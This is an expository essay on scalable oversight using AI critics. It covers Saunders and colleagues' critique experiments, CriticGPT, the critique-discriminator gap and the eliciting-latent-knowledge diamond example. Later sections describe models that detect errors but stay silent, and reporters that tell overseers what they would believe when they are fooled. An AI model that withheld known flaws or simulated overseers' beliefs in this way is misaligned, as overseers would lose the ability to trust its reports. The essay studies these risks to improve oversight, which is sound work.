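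While these studies are about models checking answers, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested people checking critiques. Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice exam questions at different stages. At the first, they answered the questions. At the second, they saw two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the third, they judged two such critiques. Accuracy on school math rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, and each stage took about the same time per question.

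However, people at the later stages could see all the earlier work, so each final answer took much more labor. When the researchers put the same total effort into majority votes, independent answers reached 82% and critiques 87%. In three of the other four subjects, judging critiques beat a vote among critiques by less than three percentage points, and in the fourth the two tied. The results were also weaker when the answers and critiques came from an AI model that was better at the task than the people. On harder math questions, people scored 44% alone and 69% after comparing two answers from the model Qwen2.5-72B. Adding the model's critiques raised this only to 70%, and adding its critiques of those critiques lowered it to 66%. The main tests had 64 questions per subject, so differences this small could easily be noise, but they give little support to the idea that each layer makes judging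 easier.

### Critiques that are hard to check

Saunders and colleagues told raters to write specific critiques that did not combine unrelated problems. This works for a wrong date or a faulty line of code, but some flaws involve many lines. Suppose two parts of a banking program each lock one account and then wait for the other account to become free. Either part works alone, but if both run at once, they can wait for each other forever. A critique has to describe the whole sequence of events, and the rater has to follow it. Sometimes the critic can instead offer an input that makes the program fail, as with the averaging function, and the rater can run the program to check. Leike points out that running the code is unsafe if it might contain something malicious, and that rewriting such code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. A long written argument may have no equivalent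 of a failing input, and in debate a dishonest arguer can hide an error where an honest opponent cannot pinpoint it.

Omissions are easy to confirm when the missing material is in front of the rater. One summary in Saunders and colleagues' paper describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says it should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater can confirm this from a quotation, because the passage names Minecraft and the summary doesn't. When the researchers added quotations to critiques, raters saved a little under a minute, though highlighting wording shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much. But to confirm a critique such as "nothing in this program checks the user's input", a rater has to look everywhere the check might be, which can take almost as long as reviewing the program unaided.

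Policy questions can be worse, because a critique may raise a question as hard as the original. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change. Suppose a critic says that the plan's carbon tax would drive steelmaking abroad and leave global emissions unchanged. To judge this, the rater needs an economic forecast, which may depend on predictions about climate change and how other countries respond to it. Saunders and colleagues accept that for some tasks, no form of help that is easier to check may exist. Leike's more modest goal requires such help only for alignment research. He argues that if this research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. That would be a problem for human researchers too, but the argument doesn't show that alignment research is easy to evaluate.

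Matters of taste raise a different problem, because V in the notation above then depends on who is judging. If one rater accepts the critique that a poem is too sentimental and another accepts that it is too cold, every poem may have a valid critique. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this but think critics could still be useful, since raters could rank critiques by how much they care about each point and developers could adapt a model to individual preferences. Judging critiques also seems to involve some of the same disagreements as judging answers. In their data, raters agreed about 75% of the time on which critique was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which summary was better. But ranking critiques requires deciding which flaws matter, which is harder than deciding whether a flaw exists.

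### When the critic finds nothing or is wrong

Even if every critique were easy to check, a rater would still have to decide what it means when a critic reports no flaw. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), Sinha, Goel and colleagues gave language models 324 incorrect programs from the competition site Codeforces and asked for an input on which each would fail. A script could check any proposed input by comparing the faulty program's output with that of a correct one. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs when prompted directly, although its competition rating suggested that it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Showing it the correct solution hardly helped. The researchers favored programs with subtle faults and removed those that random tests could break, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the figure doesn't indicate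 how often today's critics would succeed. But the result shows that finding a flaw can be harder than solving the problem, even when a script can check the critique.

Suppose half of a set of programs are wrong, and a critic finds 9% of the faulty ones and never raises a false alarm. When it finds nothing wrong with a program, the chance that the program is faulty is

0.5 × 0.91 / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5) ≈ 48%,

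barely lower than the 50% the rater started with. With a critic that finds 90% of the faulty programs, the chance would fall to about 9%. So what silence is worth depends on how often the critic misses flaws, which is hardest to measure on the tasks where nobody knows the right answer. A critic could also stay silent on purpose. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant asks how repeatedly fixing the problems an AI points out could ever lead to justified confidence that none remain. Fixing them makes the program better, but that confidence needs separate evidence that the critic would have found any others.

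A critic can also make a persuasive but false criticism of a good answer. Saunders and colleagues warn that raters may be unable to tell this from a sound criticism of a bad answer. For example, a critic might say that a function crashes on an empty list because line 8 reads the first item. Line 8 does read the first item, so a hurried rater may agree and mark the function down. But line 2 already returns a result for empty lists, so line 8 never runs in that case. The rater could find this out by testing the function or reading all of it, which is the kind of work the critique was supposed to save.

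If another model can reply "line 2 handles empty lists", the rater again has only one line to check. With only the critique, the rater would have to find that rebuttal unaided. In the notation of the complexity analogy, the reply R adds another step, giving ∃A ∀C ∃R, which means that there is an answer such that every critique has a successful reply. The rater now has to judge only the reply, but the reply can be false too, so the exchange helps only if it ends with a claim that the rater can check.

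Leike suggests a rule for claims that nobody can settle this way. If a model's code relies on an intuition that the model can't support with evidence, the assistant should point out the lack of evidence, and people should reject the code. A rater may find it easier to check that a step has no proof than that it is wrong. People following this rule would also reject some code that works, and Leike accepts that developers might then have to use much less efficient programs or do the work themselves.

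## The 2022 experiment with critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries, which most careful readers can judge. They trained language models to summarize texts and to critique summaries, then compared how many flaws raters found with and without the critiques. Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more. In a second test, people had deliberately hidden flaws in the summaries, so the results show more clearly that the critiques helped raters see real problems and did not just lead them to report more complaints.

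### One model for five tasks

The base task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing what a text says about one topic. For example, a question might ask what a Wikipedia article says about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, or what a short story says about a character's disappearance. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Raters wrote one to eight questions about each text and avoided topics they could summarize by searching for a keyword. They usually included one topic the text did not cover, for which the right answer was blank. The dataset had more than 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 texts.

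Raters also provided examples of four other tasks, and the researchers trained a single model on all five:

| Task | Output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary of what the text says about the topic | 6,235 |
| Flaw check | Yes or no: does this answer have a flaw? | 31,279 |
| Critique | A description of one flaw | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness check | Yes or no: is this critique valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
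| Refinement | A better answer, written with or without a critique to follow | 14,323 |

For the summary that failed to mention Minecraft, the refinement places the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft".

The researchers collected this data in three rounds, because most of the tasks required output from a model. First, raters wrote answers, and the researchers trained a model to write similar ones. Raters then scored this model's answers from 1 to 7, listed any flaws and rewrote the answers to fix them. An answer counted as flawed if the rater listed at least one flaw. After further training, the model could also write critiques, and raters judged whether these were valid and helpful.

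Training used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. The model learned to predict what raters had written or chosen, so its critiques imitate theirs.

Because one model performs all five tasks, the critic is exactly as capable as the model it criticizes. A weaker critic might fail to point out an error only because it could not recognize it. Developers also have no stronger model to criticize their most capable one, so they would learn little about supervising it from an experiment with a stronger critic. Joint training also let Saunders and colleagues compare how well a model detects flaws with how well it explains them, and on summaries it was worse at explaining them.

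The two yes-or-no tasks provide scores as well. To score a critique, the researchers asked the model whether it was helpful and looked at the probabilities of the two possible replies:

helpfulness score = Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

The researchers used this score to sort critiques, and a similar score from the flaw check to choose between answers. The model had to write a critique even if the answer was perfect, so raters had to reject unfounded complaints.

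### What raters did with eight critiques

For each question in the main experiment, the researchers prepared three answers. Their best model wrote the first. A rater wrote the second honestly, then wrote a misleading third with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. Six other raters, who had not seen the text before, each judged one answer, so each answer had one rater with critiques and one without. The researchers used texts of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, longer than those in training, because they expected a larger effect on long texts.

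The raters had no time limit and had to write as many different critiques of the answer as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. For each critique they chose a severity from "minor" to "critical" and a category, such as missing information or inaccuracy. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

Raters in the assisted group saw up to eight critiques from the model that had produced the AI-written answers. The researchers generated the critiques at different levels of randomness, removed duplicates and put those with the highest helpfulness scores first. Each score appeared next to its critique. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

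Assisted raters listed more flaws in all three kinds of answer. They were also harsher. For the model's answers, the results were:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in which the rater reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Assisted raters submitted about 50% more critiques than unassisted raters, but most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. Perhaps the model had already listed what they would have written, or perhaps they searched less carefully once they had a list in front of them.

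The extra flaws took little extra time. An earlier trial, which also tried showing four critiques, gives the average for each answer:

| Critiques shown | Minutes spent | Flaws listed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Raters shown eight critiques listed over 75% more flaws than unassisted raters did in the same time. Four critiques may have saved raters about half a minute, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

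Most of the additional flaws that raters found with assistance were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints about missing information. Assisted raters also found more major and critical flaws and somewhat more inaccuracies. One of the samples that Saunders and colleagues published is an answer listing the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury, such as preparing the budget and handling taxation. The unassisted rater found nothing wrong and gave it a 7. The assisted rater gave it a 5 after accepting a critique that the answer should say the Treasury is the island's finance department. The model had given this critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17. The assisted rater's verdict was arguably worse, because the question was about the Treasury's responsibilities and the answer made it fairly obvious that the Treasury was a finance department.

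### Why the researchers needed planted flaws

The critic could have produced more critiques and lower ratings either by revealing real problems or by leading raters to accept false or trivial ones. The researchers could not tell which was happening because nobody had an independent list of the flaws in the model's answers.

The misleading answers solved part of this problem. The people who wrote them had also recorded the intended flaw, usually one per answer. They later checked whether each rater had found it and judged whether the rater's other critiques were valid. A critic that only made raters more suspicious might produce more complaints, but it would be much less likely to lead raters to the intended flaw.

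| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Critiques per answer that were valid and novel | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

Saunders and colleagues say that raters with critiques found the planted flaws 50% more often, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of about two-thirds. If the errors in the two percentages are independent, the standard error of the 18-point difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 32 points. The critiques very likely helped, but the benefit could be slight or large. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

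Four of the published samples show how this worked for individual answers:

| Topic | Planted flaw | Unassisted rater | Assisted rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990 | Soldiers came for her mother (it was her father) | Found it | Found it |
| Azerbaijan's interior ministry | The ministry prevents crimes by judges | Reported two omissions but missed the flaw | Accepted a critique that pointed it out |
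| The character of Andrew Birkin | He moved into a silver bus | Wrote only that some details were wrong | Accepted a critique that the text mentions no such move |
| The Isle of Man Treasury | The answer hides how many other duties there are | Missed it | Missed it |

In the Birkin case, the unassisted rater noticed that something was wrong, but nobody could use their comment to correct the summary or confirm the complaint. The critique was more useful because it identified a specific claim that a reader can look for in the text. The Treasury case is harder because the answer contains nothing false. A rater would have to know how long the full list of duties is, and none of the critiques the assisted rater used mentioned this.

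In the Yafa case, the assisted rater marked the error as critical but gave the summary 7 out of 7. This was probably a slip, perhaps from reading the scale backwards, but a reward model trained on such ratings would have learned to score the false summary as perfect. The unassisted rater called the same error only "major" and gave the summary a 5.

The share of valid critiques barely changed, so raters did not accept suggestions so freely that the quality of their lists collapsed. But the lists grew longer, and the figures in the table imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per answer. That does little harm if somebody later checks every critique, but it could matter if the rater lowers the score for each one. Valid and novel critiques rose from 0.18 to 0.24, an increase smaller than its uncertainty, so the test provides good evidence of help only for planted flaws.

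Every answer in this check had a real flaw, so the check also could not measure how often critiques lead raters to reject a sound answer. Assisted raters found more to criticize in honest human answers too, but nobody had established which of those answers were sound. The planted flaws also varied in how hard they were to spot. In two of the ten published samples, the misleading answer was blank even though the text covered the topic, and the unassisted rater caught the flaw both times.

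### Whether critics keep up with better writers

The model in the experiment criticized its own answers. Recognizing a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, so a model may catch errors that it failed to avoid when writing. As models improve, their summaries contain fewer obvious errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to point out. If critiques improved more slowly than answers, such a critic would become less useful as people needed it more.

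Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of different capability. Because the models had started from different training data, the researchers ranked them by loss after fine-tuning, which measures how badly a model predicts the human examples, rather than by size alone. A "larger" model in these results is one with a lower loss.

Answers from larger models were harder to criticize. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the strongest model's answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. Even when raters had found a flaw, a given critic was less likely to write a helpful critique if the answer came from a larger model. But larger models were also better critics, and this more than made up for the added difficulty. When each model criticized its own flawed answers, larger models wrote helpful critiques more often.

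The researchers looked for the same pattern in four artificial tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. Two were the addition and 3-SAT puzzles. In the third, the model put a list of words in alphabetical order, and a critique pointed out a missing word, an extra word, or two adjacent words in the wrong order. In the fourth, the model answered several multiple-choice questions about a text, and a critique corrected one of the answers. The trends were generally similar but less consistent. Comparing models of different sizes is complicated because each learned to criticize answers from a model of its own size, so their training data partly differed.

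Saunders and colleagues write that they have "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They also did not know whether the trend would hold if developers trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning. This matters for the long-term argument because reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, can reward a writer for errors that raters accept. Most critiques in the training data were of answers from fairly capable models. This could have favored larger models in the comparison, though the researchers thought the effect was small.

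The trend also depends on what raters call "helpful". In one published sample, the model's summary of an article about Mike Pompeo contains the word "principals" where it should say "principles". All five distinct critiques are about this word. Three suggest the right spelling, and the rater marked all three as helpful. Another summary fails to mention a group of characters called the Transitioners. Three critiques say that it could mention them, but only one counted as helpful. A higher share of helpful critiques therefore does not mean that a model has become better at finding serious flaws. Saunders and colleagues sometimes asked raters to mark which critiques were "clearly helpful", meaning unambiguously helpful and not nitpicks, but their main measure was whether raters called a critique helpful, yes or no.

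When raters judged critiques of flawed answers from several models, they found critiques written by people helpful substantially more often than the best model's. They found the best model's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier model for following instructions, though InstructGPT did surprisingly well given that it had no training on this task.

### Using critiques to rewrite answers

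Another way to test a critique is to see whether it helps someone improve the answer. Saunders and colleagues had the model itself revise answers, either in response to a critique or by direct refinement, without one. Raters then chose between the new version and the original. The model could keep the original if its flaw check did not rate the rewrite as better, so it did not have to change an answer that was already good.

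Large models improved on the original answers both by refining them directly and by refining them with a critique. Small models gained little or nothing, and they were exceptionally bad at using critiques when the researchers removed the option of keeping the original. Refining with a critique beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score.

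Writing and scoring several critiques takes more computation than rewriting once, so a fair comparison has to allow the alternatives a similar amount. The researchers tried two:

1. The model wrote eight new answers from scratch and kept the one that its flaw check liked best. This did about as well as using the best critique.

2. The model rewrote the original eight times without a critique and kept the best version. This seemed to do better than using a critique, though the results were noisy.

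So critiques contained information that large models could use, but a developer who only wanted better summaries might have used the same computing power more effectively without them. A sample about a 1997 cricket tournament shows why. The original summary named the three teams, and the best critique was that it should also mention the winner. The model added "Sri Lanka won the tournament" both when it revised the summary using this critique and when it rewrote the summary without one. A critique adds little when the model can find the improvement unprompted, but it may still help a rater who would not have noticed the omission.

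### What the experiment left open

Saunders and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. Because the task was easy, they warn that a positive result might not carry over to a harder one. The easy task could also have made the benefit of critiques look smaller than it would be elsewhere, because a rater has little time to save on a short summary, while someone reviewing a large program might save hours.

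The critic's training data also limits the result, because the critic learned from critiques written by the same pool of raters that it later helped. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a way to "bootstrap" the raters into being more careful. A tired rater could see what an attentive colleague might have written about a similar summary, which would be enough to improve today's labels. But a model that learns only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written, and the long-term argument for critics depends on their finding problems that people would not have thought of. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained code critics with RLHF, which can reward a useful critique even if no person would have written it.

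The researchers also did not use the assisted raters' judgments to train a model to write better summaries, which is the step that is supposed to make critiques valuable for alignment. They list this as a next step, followed by training assistants that help people judge the first assistants. The experiment therefore did not test the fifth premise, that better verdicts train better models, or the idea of repeating the process. It also did not compare critiques with other kinds of help, such as explanations of why an answer is right, which the researchers thought might suit many tasks better. Repeating the work would require large models, several rounds of training and a lot of human labor, although the researchers released their training data and the results of the assistance experiment.

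OpenAI nevertheless called this kind of assistance "an important pillar" of its alignment strategy. It hoped to eventually build assistants that could do all the mental work of evaluation, so that people would only have to state their preferences.

Alignment researchers' early responses were interested but cautious. One who had previously worked with the OpenAI team thought that using AI to help people notice subtle problems was a critical step in the most realistic alignment plans of the time. This researcher considered the experiment probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, but thought that the AI helped only slightly and that the case for the overall approach was not yet convincing. The researcher found the planted flaws more persuasive than the other tests, and thought the gains from rewriting were too small to rule out explanations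 other than good critiques. The cricket critique struck the researcher as typical but not very satisfying, because it was unclear how much detail a short summary should include. Another reader thought the results held little surprise for anyone who already expected larger models to do better at most tasks, and complained that the paper reported each model's loss but not its number of parameters.

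The former colleague's preferred test would measure whether critiques make raters faster and more accurate, using the judgment of other people who had read the text carefully. Saunders and colleagues started with a version of this test, in which raters compared answers, but dropped it when the accuracy gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise.

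## Flaws a model can detect but not explain

The third premise is that a model able to tell an answer is bad can also show a person why. A proofreader may be sure that a sentence is wrong without being able to name the rule it breaks, and a critic with the same limitation would leave raters unaware of some of the flaws it had detected. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to detect and explain flaws in summaries, and it was better at detecting them than at explaining them. OpenAI concluded that its models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate", and called reducing this gap an important priority. More training might get a model to mention flaws it leaves out, but if the model can't explain a flaw, training may not remove that limit on its critiques.

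### Measuring generation, discrimination and critique

To compare the skills on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how good an answer each skill would help someone choose:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and the researchers keep the one that its flaw check rates as less likely to be flawed.
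- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe critique. An invalid critique counts as least severe.

The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the critique-discriminator gap (CD gap) is D minus C.

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and whether one answer is right doesn't affect the next. Two answers to the same question can turn out in three ways:

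| Pair | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

The choice matters only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. A perfect discriminator always picks the right one, so D = 36% + 48% = 84%.

Now suppose a critic exposes half of the wrong answers and never writes a convincing critique of a right one. In half of the mixed pairs, the person sees a valid critique of the wrong answer and picks the other. In the rest, neither answer has a valid critique, so the person guesses. They pick the right answer in 50% + 25% = 75% of mixed pairs, which gives C = 36% + 0.75 × 48% = 72%. The GD gap is 24 points, and the GC and CD gaps are 12 points each.

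False alarms widen the CD gap. If the person also accepted false critiques of a quarter of the right answers, and flipped a coin whenever they accepted critiques of both answers or of neither, they would choose correctly in only 62.5% of mixed pairs. C would fall to 66%, and the CD gap would grow to 18 points.

Comparing two answers to the same question is more useful than counting how often the flaw check is correct. A strong model writes few flawed answers, so a flaw check that always replied "no flaw" would look accurate. A flaw check could also do well by recognizing difficult questions, without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Neither strategy would help it pick the better of two answers to the same question.

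Saunders and colleagues scored the chosen answers in several ways, including how often they beat an ordinary answer from the same model. G's win rate is 50% by definition, and even always picking the better of two answers cannot give a win rate above 75%. When answers are only right or wrong, using win rates also halves every gap between scores, so in the example above D would be 62% and C 56%.

### What the gaps mean for training

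A positive GD gap means that the model can recognize some of its own worse answers, so developers could use the flaw check as a reward to improve its output. A positive GC gap means that they could use critiques that a person has checked in the same way. Developers can therefore get some idea of whether a reward would be useful before running reinforcement learning.

Saunders and colleagues describe, in an appendix they label highly speculative, what could happen if a model could not use critiques to show raters why its best answers were better. Suppose a model could learn to write secure code if it always received the correct reward, but could not show raters what was wrong with a less secure version. Raters would score both versions alike, so training would not favor the secure one. Further training could then produce code that looked good to raters only because no critique exposed its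 flaws.

Closing the CD gap is a more ambitious goal. It would mean that whenever the model recognized a poor answer, it could explain to a person why it was poor. Saunders and colleagues think this could be a substantial step towards solving the technical problem of alignment, because people could then easily notice misleading answers.

If the discriminator is better than the critic, developers could use it as the reward and do without explanations. Saunders and colleagues reply that on difficult tasks, nobody can supply the correct labels needed to train the discriminator. They imagine a common security hole that no person has discovered. Raters would label code containing the hole as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. But a critic trained to write critiques that people accept after checking might point out the hole, because people could confirm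 it once they knew where to look. On such tasks a critic could outperform the discriminator, though it would still miss any hole it could not explain.

### Results for summaries and puzzles

D and C were both higher than G, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT puzzles, but negative for addition and for RACE, in which the model answered multiple-choice questions about a text. It was also negative for alphabetizing words, according to an appendix.

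For summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the flaws they could detect and the flaws they could explain was about the same as in small models. The gap may have shrunk with size on most of the puzzles. On RACE the trend went the other way, but the critiques there were already almost as good as they could be.

Some of the gap on summaries came from using only one critique per answer. People chose better when they saw the critique that the model scored as most helpful out of eight, and better still when they saw all eight. The model could therefore write some of the missing critiques but had not done so on its first attempt. Even with eight critiques, people seemed to choose less well than the discriminator, so the remaining critiques did not appear in eight attempts.

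Choosing among four answers by critique severity gave better results than choosing between two, but choosing among eight may have been worse than choosing among four, though the results were noisy. If the decline is real, critiques become less reliable when used to choose among more answers, much as reward models do when training exploits their errors. A larger set of answers is more likely to include one that is bad in a way the critic misses.

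The result for summaries also depends on people's judgments of quality. The planted errors had shown that raters miss flaws, and Saunders and colleagues warn that their measurements would be especially unreliable if raters consistently missed the same kinds. The flaw check had learned to predict when raters would find fault with an answer, and raters then judged the answers it chose, so some of its advantage may have come from predicting what raters notice.

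### Why the gap does not measure hidden knowledge directly

The CD gap can be negative because C includes help from the person who checks the critiques (or, in the puzzles, from a program). A negative gap therefore doesn't show that the model can explain flaws it cannot detect. On RACE, a critique names a question that the model answered wrongly and gives the correct option. A model that cannot tell whether an answer is wrong can still guess, and the program accepts the critique only if the guess is correct.

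Suppose the discriminator in the earlier example does no better than chance, so that D is 60%. The critic knows no more than the discriminator, but its guesses happen to identify the error in 20% of wrong answers, and the checker rejects all its other guesses. In mixed pairs, the right answer wins 20% of the time because of a lucky critique and another 40% by coin flip. C is then 36% + 0.6 × 48% = 64.8%, and the CD gap is −4.8 points, even though the model has no hidden ability to explain flaws.

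Saunders and colleagues call this a real advantage of involving a person, but expect it to shrink as models get better at predicting which critiques people will accept. They suspect that the negative gaps would become positive if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the check, but did not test this on the puzzles.

A discriminator can also use clues that correlate with flaws but don't identify them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize a rater's writing style and have learned that this rater's summaries often contain flaws. Similarly, a discriminator for code might lower its score for inconsistent spacing because careless programmers tend to write more bugs. Both clues could improve its guesses, but neither points to a flaw that a rater could confirm or a programmer could fix. A positive CD gap may therefore partly reflect correct guesses based on such clues, rather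 than critiques the model is withholding. Saunders and colleagues expected this to make the gap harder to close on realistic tasks than on puzzles, where these clues are absent.

### Bugs that CriticGPT's discriminators missed

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in their work on CriticGPT. They trained discriminators on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good. They mainly tested whether a discriminator could recognize code in which a rater had deliberately inserted a bug. To make the discriminators as strong as possible, they added much more good and bad code from other sources to the training data. Small discriminators still performed poorly, but performance improved steadily with size.

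McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract a model's knowledge about an answer. If it were, a critic of similar ability should rarely find a bug that the discriminator had missed. But in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminators' scores were also not especially good at predicting how well critics would do. The paper left the CD gap for later work.

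The result is good evidence that D is not an upper limit on C, but weaker evidence that critics can explain everything they detect. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often the discriminator recognized the faulty code but the critic missed the bug, and these are the cases that matter for the third premise. The comparison also favored the critics, because a critique can contain several comments and counts as catching the bug if one of them describes it, whereas the discriminator gives only one number. Writing comments may also have helped the critic find the bug, as working through a sum on paper helps a person notice a mistake.

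### Errors that models correct without reporting

More recent work also finds that detecting an error and explaining it are separate skills. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for rating a critique as high quality whenever its final verdict on the answer was correct. A critique can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, and *RealCritic* shows cases where CriticBench gave such critiques full credit. A rater who relied on one of them would be right to mark the answer down but would look for the error in the wrong place.

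*Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a critic in two stages, first to tell whether an answer is wrong and then to give feedback that helps another model correct it. In one published example, a critic trained only to imitate sample critiques misses an error that the critic trained with both stages finds. In another, the critic detects the error after the first stage but doesn't add a suggestion that leads to a correct answer until after the second. These examples are consistent with the idea that some of the gap exists because models haven't been trained to explain flaws, but they are too few to show how much of the gap such training would close.

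Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that correct errors without mentioning them. Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer. The researchers used GPT-5 to insert one arithmetic mistake into this working, then let the model continue. In one case, the mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried it through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

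The three DeepSeek-R1 models tested often recovered silently from mistakes. On grade-school math problems, they reached the right answer without correcting their wrong working in 55–78% of cases, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, they recovered silently in 41–59% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly more often, in 42.7% of the easier cases and 81.9% of the harder ones, and recovered silently in 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

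A model could reach the right answer this way without noticing the mistake, by remembering the solution or by solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested these explanations by using new, unpublished problems and by hiding the original question, which left the model with only the faulty working. The silent recoveries continued. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary correct runs. Pushing the activity in this direction made the models better at identifying mistakes, and pushing it the other way made them worse. This suggests that the model had some information about the error that never appeared in the text.

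But silent recovery almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes, occurring in at most 1.9% of all problems, including those the model worked through correctly. The model with the highest rate ended its working with a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of problems, so it recovered in about 11% of those cases (1.9 / 17.5). An inserted slip in simple arithmetic is easier to detect than a mistake the model made because it misinterpreted the problem. These were also small models, and nobody had asked them for a critique here. The experiment therefore gives a clear example of a model not reporting an error, but little reason to think that models detect most of their own errors.

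### The objection from latent knowledge

The evidence so far mostly concerns flaws that a person could check if the model pointed them out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a harder case, in which a model has information that people cannot confirm. Saunders and colleagues cite this work when discussing the limitations of their own research. They accept that their approach assumes a model can put the flaw into words, and that the CD gap could remain large even after much effort.

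The main example is a simpler version of Christiano's story about events off camera, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. One sequence replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The system must account for the swap to predict the video correctly, but the video shows only a diamond on its pedestal.

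Developers could use simple scenes, in which people are sure of the answer, to train an additional part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues call this part the reporter. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the system's own information about a scene into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabeled some of the simple scenes, the human simulator would fit the training data better, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

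Raters who reward the critiques they find valid could train a critic to withhold flaws they cannot check. As long as raters can check everything, a critic that reports every flaw it detects will write the same critiques as one that reports only flaws raters would accept. When raters cannot check a flaw, the more honest critic gets no reward for reporting it, and may lose some if they think it invented the flaw.

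A flaw can be easy to state, as in "The diamond is a fake," even when people cannot check the evidence for it. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no person understands. A critic could say that the camera feed is false, but a rater who examined the video and the list of actions would find nothing wrong.

Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. They assume, for the sake of argument, that debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all produce honest assistants, but they still think the approach could fail because of cost. Training a network to make predictions might be a much cheaper way to acquire knowledge than forming hypotheses, testing them and explaining the results to people. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for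 predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could be far more expensive to train, and a developer who could afford only the first would have a model that used knowledge the AI assistants could not explain.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that critiques could fail this way, but the objection doesn't establish how often they would. But under Christiano's worst-case standard, one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. A developer who wants better labels for today's code can reasonably ignore the transistor attack, while someone who plans to use critics to supervise much more capable systems has less reason to ignore it.

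Saunders and colleagues' setup also avoids some of the work of finding flaws because the same model writes the answers and the critiques, so the critic does not have to rediscover the writer's knowledge. But training will not necessarily reward the critic for reporting that knowledge over predicting what a rater will accept.

People could also act on a warning that they don't understand. In the vault example, a truthful "no" to the question of whether the diamond is still there is enough for them to reject the plan, even if they don't know how the swap works. Leike's rule of rejecting code that a model cannot support with evidence is similarly cautious. But people need a reason to believe the warnings, and to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. A good record on cases they can check is not enough, because a human simulator would have the same record.

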